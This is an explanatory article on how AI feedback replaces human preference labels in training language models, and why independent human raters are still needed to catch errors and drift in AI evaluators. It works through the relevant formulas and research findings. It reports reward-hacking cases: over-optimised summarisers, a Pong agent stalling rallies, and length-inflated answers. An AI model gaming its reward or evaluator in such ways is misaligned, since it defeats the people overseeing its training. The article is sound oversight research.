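# Replacing human raters with AI feedback and losing an independent check on AI evaluators

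## The two jobs of human labels

Companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on comparisons between answers. A person reads two answers to the same request and records which one is better. This record is called a human preference label. With enough labels, a developer can train a model to give answers that people like, even on tasks such as summarising or giving advice, where no program can check whether the answer is right. Increasingly, another AI model makes the comparison, and the labels, scores or critiques it produces are called AI feedback.

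Human labels also had a second, easier-to-overlook use, which was checking automatic scores. A developer who scores outputs automatically can ask people to judge some of the same outputs and see where their judgments differ from the scores. Switching to AI feedback does not have to end that check, but it removes the most obvious source of human judgments for it.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

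In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. Someone or something has to produce the reward, but no person can watch thousands of hours of a system's attempts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge less than 1% of what the system did. The raters watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from video games and simulated robots, and picked the better clip in each pair. A second model learned to predict their picks, and its predictions served as the reward. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, a simulated robot learned to do backflips.

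The second model is a reward model. It is trained on preference labels to score each output, and further training is then used to raise that score. Three years later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to text. The OpenAI team hired people to compare short summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a young man asked for tips for a first date at the beach. Suppose a rater sees two summaries of it, A and B, and only A mentions that the couple will cycle there. The rater picks A.

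The reward model reads the post together with one summary and outputs a single number. To connect such numbers with a choice between two summaries, developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. The right-hand side applies the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, to their difference. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives about 0.73, so the reward model in effect predicts that a rater will pick A 73% of the time. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

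Training then compares the prediction with the rater's choice. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. It is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. An algorithm adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty over the whole collection of comparisons (Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832), so a label that contradicts the current scores changes them more than one that agrees.

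In the last step, the language model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write summaries that score well. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty when the language model moved too far from its starting point, partly because the reward model had been trained only on summaries of a certain kind. No person needs to read anything at this stage. Each choice a rater made earlier has slightly changed the reward model, which now scores summaries of posts that the rater never saw.

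InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model, extended the recipe from summaries to general instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking is an efficient way to collect labels because nine ranked answers contain 36 pairs. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, still describe the formula as standard, with one extra term for how noisy the labels are.

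### Training signal and reference

So far, the labels have served only as a training signal, which determines what the model is rewarded for. Their other job is to provide a reference outside the scoring system that people can use to tell when the scores are wrong.

Stiennon and colleagues used human labels for both jobs. They trained a series of language models against an early version of their reward model, some lightly and some very hard, then had their labelers compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries, but with harder training the labelers' approval fell below what the reward model predicted. In the end the scores were "anti-correlated with human preferences", meaning that people tended to think worse of the summaries with higher scores. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once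 it becomes a target. The team found the problem because they went back to the labelers, and nothing in the reward model's own output would have revealed it.

Ouyang and colleagues went a step further and gave part of the checking to different people. Their main test was human ratings of the model's answers, and besides the labelers who had produced the training data they brought in others who had produced none of it. These held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. In a related experiment, reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labelers they had not learned from with 69.6%. So a little of what a reward model picks up is the taste of its own raters, though apparently not much. (The new labelers came through the same vendors, which makes this a fairly gentle test.)

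An AI model does well at the first job, providing labels for training. Training can work with many wrong labels as long as the errors are scattered, because they roughly cancel over thousands of comparisons. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained one summarising model on AI labels and another on human labels. People preferred these models to the starting model 71% and 73% of the time, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. But this evidence that AI labels are good enough for training came from human raters, who were still doing the second job of acting as the reference.

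When human labels serve as a reference for checking an AI evaluator, accuracy alone is not enough. Their errors also need to be unrelated to the evaluator's. An AI evaluator is any AI model that scores or compares outputs, whether for training or for testing (some sources use "judge" or "autorater"). Examples include a reward model and a chatbot that a company instructs to mark customer-service replies out of ten. Suppose the evaluator picks the wrong answer in 20 pairs out of 100. A second copy of it makes the same 20 mistakes, so comparing the two reveals none of them. Now suppose a person gets 25 pairs wrong, but for unrelated reasons. That person will contradict the evaluator on about 15 of its 20 mistakes, which makes them a far better check than the second copy despite being less accurate.

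This check is noisy, because the same person will also contradict the evaluator on about 20 of the 80 pairs it got right. A single disagreement therefore justifies a closer look but doesn't prove the evaluator wrong. Real raters are about this noisy. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

Unlike the copy, the person provides an independent correction signal, meaning judgments whose errors do not depend on the AI evaluator's errors, so that disagreement can expose the evaluator's mistakes. Editors who grade a random sample of summaries without seeing the evaluator's scores would supply one. "Human baseline" is a weaker term for any set of human judgments that someone can compare an AI evaluator with. For example, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used careful human labels on 1,918 sentences to show that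 an AI fact-checker was more accurate than people overall but less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. A human baseline gives an independent correction signal only if the people making the judgments did not rely on the evaluator or something much like it.

### Wrong from the start, or changed since

Different kinds of evaluator error call for different checks. Some errors are present from the start. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with minimal edits, then tested whether the reward model scored the improved versions higher. When the edits made a summary shorter, the reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The reward model was biased towards longer summaries. This bias is stable, so a developer who measures it once can correct for it as long as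 the model and the kind of text stay the same.

Other faults appear later. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a company that uses an AI judge, hosted by an outside provider, to score its product's replies and alerts staff when the average drops. If the average falls after the provider swaps in a new version of the judge or someone rewrites the scoring instructions, the company can't tell from the scores alone whether the product got worse or the judge got stricter. It may then undo a good update or ship a bad one. Li notes that research on the reliability of AI judges has mostly treated their errors as a fixed distortion, which leaves out judges that change over time.

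Evaluator drift is a change over time in how an AI evaluator scores the same material, or in how far its scores differ from human judgment. For example, an evaluator has drifted if it gave a stored reply 8 out of 10 in March and gives the same reply 6 in June.

The second half of that definition matters because an evaluator can drift without changing, if the outputs it scores change. The reward model that Stiennon and colleagues over-trained against stayed frozen, but the summaries changed until its scores meant little. They found an even clearer case in ROUGE, an old metric that uses a fixed formula to score a summary by its word overlap with a human-written one. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from models that had learned only by imitating human-written ones, but about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the model trained with human feedback.

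Christiano and colleagues had the same problem with the video game Pong. When their reward model learned only from comparisons gathered at the start of training, the playing program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score any, which led to endless identical rallies. The labels in this test came from a program with access to the true game score, so the problem was outdated labels, not careless raters. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to continue while the system learns.

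So no single check covers everything. One comparison with human judgments at launch would catch the length bias but miss anything that changed later. Rescoring the same stored replies each month would catch the change in the provider's new version, but not the problem with the frozen reward model, which always gives the old summaries the same scores. To catch that, a developer needs new human judgments of current summaries.

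### When the reference is a model too

New human judgments cost money. Labelers spent thousands of hours on the training set for the Reddit summaries alone. Researchers who study how reward models fail have also faced this cost, and some of them stopped using human judgments as the reference several years ago.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to measure exactly how far training can push against a reward model before quality drops, which takes far more labels than they could afford to buy from people. So they appointed a large reward model as the "gold" standard and let it play the part of the human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the researchers tracked the gold score as they optimised against the smaller models. For the simplest method, which generates many answers and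 keeps the one with the highest score, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original behaviour, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The score climbs at first, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. A penalty for straying, like the one in the summary experiments, did not measurably improve the trade-off between distance and gold score, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

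Aouad and colleagues repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how much further training can safely go with more labeled comparisons. By their account, the safe distance (measured as a divergence, roughly the square of d) grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million would about double it.

These experiments are sound because the gold model is correct by definition. They can show where a small reward model departs from the gold model but not where the gold model departs from people, which they don't need to do. A company that trains a real product with a large AI model as its reference also has no way to detect where that model departs from people. The company can't treat the model as correct by definition, because customers may disagree with it.

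When AI feedback replaces human labels, what can still show that the evaluator is wrong? The question matters even where the AI is more accurate than people, as the fact-checking figures suggest it is on some tasks. Even a very good evaluator makes some mistakes, and if nobody outside the system is labelling any more, it is not obvious what would reveal them.

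## How AI feedback takes the place of human preference labels

AI feedback replaced only some human labels at first. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots, wanted a helpful and harmless assistant and had been collecting separate human labels for each goal. The first experiment with AI feedback, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), kept the human labels for helpfulness and used a language model to produce all the labels for harmlessness. The reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons and 182,831 AI comparisons.

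### Labels from written principles

Bai and colleagues started with an assistant trained on human labels for helpfulness alone. They gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, then told it to criticise and rewrite each answer. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi. The assistant first recommends an app, but its rewritten answer advises against the plan because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers collected four rounds of revisions for each prompt and trained a new model on the results. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful.

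The next stage uses AI labels. The newly trained model writes two answers to each provocative prompt. Another language model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, both answers and one written principle, and must choose one of the answers. One principle is to pick the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and drew one at random for each comparison. On average, each principle was used for about 11,400 labels.

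The researchers recorded more than a letter for each comparison. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it writes one, so they could read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" and use those as the label. Suppose these are 0.7 and 0.3. If p is the probability that the reward model gives to A, its penalty is now a weighted mix:

penalty = −0.7 ln(p) − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

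The penalty is smallest when p is 0.7, which in the Bradley-Terry formula means that A scores about 0.85 higher than B. A soft label like this one shows whether the choice was obvious or nearly a tie, while a person's click on A is recorded the same way in both cases.

Soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. Bai and colleagues also tried having the feedback model reason in writing before it chose. The model usually named a winner by the end of its reasoning, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Assistants trained on those labels learned to give more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped.

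People still did much of the work. They provided the helpfulness labels, the principles and 42,496 of the provocative prompts (a model wrote the other 140,335). Crowdworkers also judged the result by talking with two versions of the assistant at a time and picking the better reply, in 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness. They found the assistant trained with AI labels for harmlessness less harmful than one trained with human labels for both harmlessness and helpfulness.

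This comparison was not quite fair to the human labels. The crowdworkers who made them had tended to reward evasive replies, such as "I can't answer that", because such replies do no harm. For the new test, Anthropic told crowdworkers that if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that engaged with the question and explained the objection. The new method was designed to produce replies of that kind. The AI labels therefore beat outdated human labels, and human labels collected under the new instructions might have done better.

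Still, written principles are easier to revise than human labels. A company that changes its mind about evasive replies can edit a sentence in its principles and have a model label everything again, while new human labels would require another round of paid work. Bai and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for developing the method.

The researchers also found that too much training against the new reward model produced assistants that were overly harsh, or that told most users who provoked them "you are valid, valued, and cared for". They rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction and thought the answers improved. The wording of a principle doesn't show that it has this effect, so someone had to read the answers to learn that the wording needed work.

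### The comparison with human labels

Anthropic had mixed human and AI labels, so its results didn't show how well each kind would work alone. Lee and colleagues, at Google, trained separate models on each. Their labelling prompt has up to four parts: instructions, a few optional worked examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". They gave the prompt to PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google model with no special training for the task, and used the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as a soft label.

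The order of the two answers affected which one the model chose. When Lee and colleagues swapped them, the largest version of PaLM 2 chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest version did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always choosing the second. To correct for this, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the scores. If answer A gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, its label is 0.6.

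This error is unusually easy to find without people, because the evaluator's choice changes when the order of the answers is swapped. Swapping would not reveal a steady preference for longer answers, which a developer can find only by comparing the evaluator's choices with some other judgment of quality.

Human labels also helped to choose the prompt. Lee and colleagues tried eleven versions and, for each task, used the one that agreed best with existing human labels. For summaries, the best prompt gave detailed instructions and asked for written reasoning, reaching 78.0% agreement. Detailed instructions with eight worked examples but no written reasoning reached only 69.8%. The AI labeller had therefore been fitted to human judgment before it labelled any training data.

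The researchers compare the 78% with 73–77% agreement among human raters and conclude that the model labels well. The comparison probably makes the model look a little better than it is, because they tested it on summary pairs where the original rater was highly confident, and those are presumably easier to label.

A small reward model was then trained on the labels and used to train the final model through reinforcement learning. The table gives results for the reward models and the final models. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the last two columns show how often people preferred the final model's responses to the starting model's. For harmless dialogue, they show the percentage of replies that people rated harmless, which was 64% for the starting model.

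| Task | Reward model's agreement with people, human labels | Same, AI labels | People's verdict on final model, human labels | Same, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% | 88% |

On every task, the reward model trained on AI labels agreed less with people than the one trained on human labels. But people liked the final models about equally on two tasks, and on the third they rated the one trained with AI labels more harmless. Lee and colleagues conclude that the way to assess a reward model is to train with it and have people evaluate the outcome. Stored human labels are a less certain guide. Of two AI labelling prompts for summaries, the one that led to the better summariser produced labels that agreed more with the human labels (78.0% against 76.1%), but the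 reward model trained on those AI labels agreed less (74.2% against 77.9%).

The human ratings are also flawed, because much of what the raters liked seems to have been length. Both trained summarisers wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and their win rates fell from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61% after a statistical correction for length. The gap between AI and human labels stayed the same, though, so the main conclusion still holds.

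That conclusion depends on the kind of human judgments that AI feedback could replace. Human labels were used to select the prompt, and human raters, three for each item, approved the finished models. The reasoning isn't circular as long as the raters are still there. But their approval covers only particular versions of PaLM 2 on three tasks. If a company takes it as permission to stop collecting human judgments and then switches to a new labeller or task, it can't repeat the human evaluation it relied on.

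A developer would also have a financial reason to stop using human raters. Lee and colleagues estimate that an AI label for a pair of summaries cost about $0.06 at the prices of the time, against $0.67 for a human one. Training on both kinds together did no better than training on human labels alone, although the researchers suggest that other ways of combining them might. If AI labels are good enough for training and adding human ones brings no visible gain, the remaining reason to pay people is to check the evaluator, and that benefit doesn't show up in the trained model's results. The researchers urge caution in medicine, law and employment, where they would treat trained human experts as the gold standard.

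### Scoring without a reward model

As the video-game and summary experiments showed, a reward model becomes less reliable as the outputs it scores change. Lee and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by dropping the reward model. In the direct version of their method, PaLM 2 scores each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The researchers average the ten possible scores, weighting each by the probability PaLM 2 assigns to it, so a 50% probability each for 7 and 8 gives 7.5. They then rescale the average to between −1 and 1 and use it as the reward.

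People preferred this version's summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. They also preferred its summaries 60% of the time to those of a model trained in the usual way with labels from the same small version of PaLM 2.

The usual procedure produces a file of labelled comparisons, so a developer can ask a person to check some of them. Direct scoring produces no such file unless the developer logs the answers and scores.

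In the test on helpful dialogue, the model that gave the scores was an exact copy of the model that training started from. The trained model still beat the starting model 66% of the time. The scoring model was at least kept frozen during training, so its way of scoring did not change.

### Models that grade themselves

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University argued that human labels limit a model to what people can judge, and that a frozen reward model can't improve. They therefore used a single model that writes answers, grades them and learns from the grades, so its grading changes along with its writing.

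The procedure starts from a small stock of human data. The team trained Meta's Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers, and on 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer out of five. No person wrote the grades in those examples. A model wrote them, and the researchers kept the ones that put answers in the same order as human raters had. After that, each round runs as follows:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
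2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. It grades each answer three times, and the average is the answer's score.
4. The best and worst answers form a preference pair, unless their scores are tied.
5. The model trains on the pairs and becomes the grader for the next round.

Step 5 uses direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

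By the definition in the last section, this evaluator drifts by design. Checking whether the change is an improvement requires data from outside the loop, and Yuan and colleagues had kept 541 human-ranked examples for this purpose. The evaluator put pairs in the same order as people 78.7% of the time after the initial training, 80.4% after one round of self-grading and 81.7% after two. It got better at matching people on this measure without any new human labels, but the share of its top-graded answers that people also ranked first fell slightly in the last round, from 44.3% to 43.2%.

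Other AI models did most of the remaining checking. GPT-4 compared the self-graded model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and Claude 2 helped decide when to stop each round of training. Over the two rounds, the self-graded model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, while its average answer more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers are known to receive higher estimates of quality, and that using language models to both train and test the system may need closer analysis because the models may share errors. They judged answers to only 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which. They also preferred the later versions, but length may have influenced them too.

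Training language models on their own grades brought little improvement in mathematics and logical reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of only the final answer.

A theoretical paper, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), takes the idea to its limit. It considers a model that uses no written grades at all. The reward for an answer y to a prompt x is the logarithm of the probability that the current model would give that answer:

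r_t(y | x) = log π_t(y | x)

Here π_t is the model in round t. Training shifts the next model's log odds between two answers by the difference in their rewards. Suppose the current model is four times as likely to write A as B. The difference in reward is log 4, so one full step multiplies the odds by four, and the next model is sixteen times as likely to write A. This is useful if the model's most likely answers tend to be right. If A is wrong, the same step makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake, because the reward contains no information from outside the model.

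### From judging answers to writing rules

Most AI feedback gives people a larger role than that. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of the field, describes AI judges that score a model's outputs during training against criteria people have defined. A list of such criteria, usually with points attached, is called a rubric. Yuan and colleagues used a simple grading prompt that gives an answer one point each for being relevant, addressing a substantial part of the question, being useful, being well organised and clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, and being an expert answer without extraneous information.

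People write a rubric before the answers exist, so they have to foresee what those answers might contain. Suppose a company scores customer-service replies and gives one point each for being polite, stating the right refund deadline and explaining the next step. A reply that does all three but also promises a discount that doesn't exist gets full marks, because nobody thought to write a rule about invented discounts. A person comparing that reply with another would have a good chance of noticing the false promise, even if nobody had foreseen it.

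An hour spent on a criterion affects every answer that a model later scores with it. Other people can also read a rubric and challenge it. Bai and colleagues point out that training on human feedback typically takes tens of thousands of labels, and that no one can feasibly summarise their combined effect, even when a company publishes them. Their own 16 principles fit on a page or two, though they chose these in a fairly ad hoc way and thought that a wider group of people should eventually revise them.

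A rule that is easy to read may still be hard to apply correctly. Yuan and colleagues compared their grading prompt with one from an earlier paper, which also used a five-point scale but described the points as levels of quality. With the same model, their prompt agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time and the earlier one 26.6%. The second figure is worse than guessing, presumably because many answers received equal grades. Both prompts look reasonable, and the researchers could tell which was better because they had human rankings to test them against. Their prompt also reserves the fifth point for answers with nothing extraneous in them, but the answers still became much longer.

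Even with a good rubric, a developer doesn't know whether the model applies it as the rubric's author intended. To find out, someone has to grade a sample of answers by hand and compare those grades with the model's, which requires the kind of human judgment the rubric was meant to replace.

### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic's written rules have grown much longer since 2022. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values in late 2025. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was part of the model's training, and the company published the full constitution in January 2026. It is over 35,000 tokens long, or perhaps 25,000 words.

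How Anthropic turns this document into training signals is less clear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, released with the model, lists reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback among the company's techniques, and mentions data from labelling services and paid contractors. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the description of training gives the goal, an assistant whose behaviour fits the constitution, but it doesn't give the method or name either technique. That may reflect a change in how Anthropic trains its models, or only a shorter description.

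Both cards contain nearly the same paragraph about crowdworkers, who help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The contents list of Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 also has an entry for crowdworkers. Human preferences therefore still have some part in making current Claude models, but the paragraph doesn't give numbers or specify whether the preferences are used to train the model, test it or both.

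Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5 and accompanied its release in the European Union, lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" as training material, along with synthetic data from large language models, including Anthropic models that are not on the market. The summary has entries for web crawling, licensed data, user data and synthetic data, but none that identifies who or what made the preference labels. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of the labels came from people, or for which topics, and can't judge how much independent human judgment remains in the process. Anthropic may not be typical of the industry, since it developed the constitutional method.

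### Jobs for human raters

Layoffs among human raters might be another sign that AI feedback is replacing them. In August 2025, more than 200 contractors who scored, rewrote and tested responses from Google AI products, such as the chatbot Gemini, lost their jobs without warning, according to Goreja (2025), who cites an investigation by the magazine WIRED. Most worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Some feared that they had trained the AI systems that then replaced them.

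Many of the workers believed instead that they had lost their jobs for complaining about pay, job security and working conditions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*, some of them heard that the project was going through a "ramp-down", and hundreds of contractors at other AI companies had also lost work. A project could ramp down because an automatic rater had taken over or because the work was finished. The layoffs would be stronger evidence of replacement if Google were known to use an AI model to score the same kinds of responses today.

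Rubrics could create work for people while reducing the number of answers that people judge. A company that scores medical answers with a rubric needs doctors to write the criteria, where it might once have hired a larger number of general raters to compare replies. Total spending on human contractors could then rise even as human preference labels became scarcer. Writing criteria takes a lot of human judgment, but it does not produce verdicts on particular answers to compare with the AI evaluator's scores. Headcounts and budgets are therefore a poor guide to whether people still provide an independent check.

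## What an independent rater reveals about an evaluator's errors

Suppose a company's AI evaluator marks customer-service replies as acceptable or unacceptable, and a person marks a sample of the same replies without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. The company wants to know whether the evaluator is getting worse, but there is no answer key, so it can only observe how often the two disagree.

### What disagreement measures

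Call the evaluator's error rate a and the person's error rate b. On a yes/no question, two raters disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, the share of replies on which they disagree is

d = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

The first term is the share of replies where only the evaluator is wrong, and the second is the share where only the person is wrong. If the evaluator is wrong on 10% of replies and the person on 20%, they disagree on 26%. If the evaluator's error rate doubles to 20%, disagreement rises to 32%.

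The evaluator now makes ten more mistakes per hundred replies, but disagreement has risen by only six. The person is right on eight of those ten replies, which adds eight disagreements. The person was already wrong on the other two, so two earlier disagreements disappear. In general, the change in disagreement equals the change in the evaluator's error rate, a, multiplied by 1 − 2b, where b is the person's error rate. Disagreement would rise by all ten points with a perfect rater and not at all with one who flipped a coin.

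Suppose the person sees the evaluator's verdicts, or consults a very similar model, and copies the answer on a share c of the replies. The person and the evaluator can't disagree on those replies, so their disagreement rate falls to 1 − c times its original value.

| Share of answers copied | Disagreement when the evaluator is wrong on 10% | Disagreement when it is wrong on 20% | Labels needed per round |
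|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26% | 32% | about 900 |
| 40% | 15.6% | 19.2% | about 1,700 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

The last column shows how many replies the person must label in each round, before and after the change, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard two-sided test at the 5% level. Copying 40% of the answers nearly doubles this number.

The problem is worse if the copying starts partway through. Suppose the person starts copying 40% of the evaluator's answers in the same month that the evaluator's error rate doubles. Disagreement then falls from 26% to 19.2%, so the evaluator appears to have improved. The example assumes that people copy at random. Someone who copies mainly on difficult replies, where the evaluator is presumably wrong more often, would hide more of its mistakes.

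Even without copying, the disagreement rate doesn't show whether the evaluator or the person is making the errors. It would also rise from 26% to 32% if the evaluator stayed the same and the person's error rate went from 20% to 27.5%, perhaps because the company had hired someone less careful.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A third rater can settle this under certain conditions. Medical statisticians worked out how, because doctors often disagree about a patient and have no definitive test to consult. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presented a method for estimating each observer's error rate when the true answers are unavailable. In one of its examples, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery.

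The review *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) explains the requirement by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent quantities in the data. Each rater has two unknown error rates, one for false alarms and one for missed cases, and the share of patients who truly have the condition is also unknown. Two raters therefore leave five unknowns. Their yes/no answers fall into four combinations, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data supply only three independent quantities. With three raters there are seven unknowns and seven quantities, which is just enough. With four raters there are nine unknowns and fifteen quantities, and statisticians can use the surplus to test whether the model fits.

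The calculation is easy to follow if each rater has a single error rate, whatever the true answer is. The disagreement formula then becomes

1 − 2d = (1 − 2a)(1 − 2b)

Three raters form three pairs, which gives three equations of this kind. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third leaves only the evaluator's error rate:

(1 − 2a)² = (1 − 2d₁)(1 − 2d₂) / (1 − 2d₃)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the evaluator's rates of disagreement with two people, and d₃ is the people's rate of disagreement with each other. Suppose these are 26%, 26% and 32%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.48 / 0.36, or 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so a is 10%. The company has found the evaluator's error rate without knowing the true answer to a single question. (It does have to assume that the evaluator is right more often than wrong, because −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64 and would put the error rate at 90%.)

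Walter and Irwig applied the full method to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers looked for thickening of the lining around the lungs. All three found none in 1,513 men and found it in 34, and they disagreed on the other 145. The calculation first treated the majority opinion as true and estimated each reader's error rates from it. It then used those rates to recalculate how likely each man was to have the condition, and repeated the process until the estimates stopped changing. By the final estimates, the readers missed roughly 24%, 36% and 25% of true cases, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. The majority opinion alone would have given only 15%, 25% and 16%.

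The second reader looks like the weakest of the three, but Walter and Irwig point out that the same results could arise if the first and third readers tended to make the same mistakes. The method assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true answer, and with only three raters there is no information left over to test that assumption.

In the company's case, a violation would make the evaluator look more accurate than it is. Suppose the second person copies the evaluator's answer on 40% of replies and otherwise works as before. The evaluator now disagrees with the first person on 26% of replies and with the second on 15.6%, and the two people disagree with each other on 29.6%. The formula gives an error rate of 5% for the evaluator, half its true value, and 23% instead of 20% for the first person, so the only independent rater looks less accurate than they are.

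*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) examines what panels of language models that classify text, for example as toxic or harmless, can tell a company that assumes nothing about independence. The paper argues that models share training text, benchmarks and training procedures, so their errors could depend on each other in any way. If any dependence is possible, the models' answers provide no information about how much of the text is toxic. The one-line proof is that any pattern of answers could have come from models that respond to toxic and harmless text in exactly the same way, so the pattern is compatible with any share of toxic text, from none to all.

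Trusted labels from outside the evaluator can limit the range in which the true share of bad replies must lie. Suppose an evaluator flags 30% of replies as bad, and a check against trusted labels shows that it catches at least 80% of bad replies and clears at least 90% of good ones. The true share of bad replies can't exceed 37.5%, because the evaluator would then flag more than 30% of replies. By similar reasoning, it can't be below about 22%. Chen and colleagues prove that bounds of this kind hold however the models' errors are related. The width of the range depends on the trusted labels, and adding more models without them doesn't narrow it.

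### Other AI models as raters

The cheapest way to add raters is to run more AI models, but models have correlated errors, meaning that they make mistakes on the same items more often than they would by chance. If their errors were independent, the error rate of a combined label would fall exponentially as the number of raters grew, according to the review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024).

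*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks among them would match a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, against 13% for random picks. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

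These baselines are rather low because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People would also often choose the same ones, but Kim and colleagues did not give the questions to people. Their comparison between models is more informative. Pairs of models shared more mistakes if they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were similar in size. After accounting for these factors, pairs of more accurate models still agreed more often on wrong answers.

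Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right on 90% of questions will be both right or both wrong on 82% of them by chance. If the actual figure is 91%, an older measure gives them a score of 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The researchers' measure, CAPA, refines the older one by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities that the models assign to each option. A CAPA score of zero means that two models agree only as much as independent models of the same accuracy would.

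Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. However, these results come from multiple-choice tests, which differ from an AI evaluator's work.

In a more recent study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of 400 pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they err on exactly the same pairs. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of pairs, a correlation of 0.56 means that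 the second contradicts only about 40% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 92% if their errors were independent.

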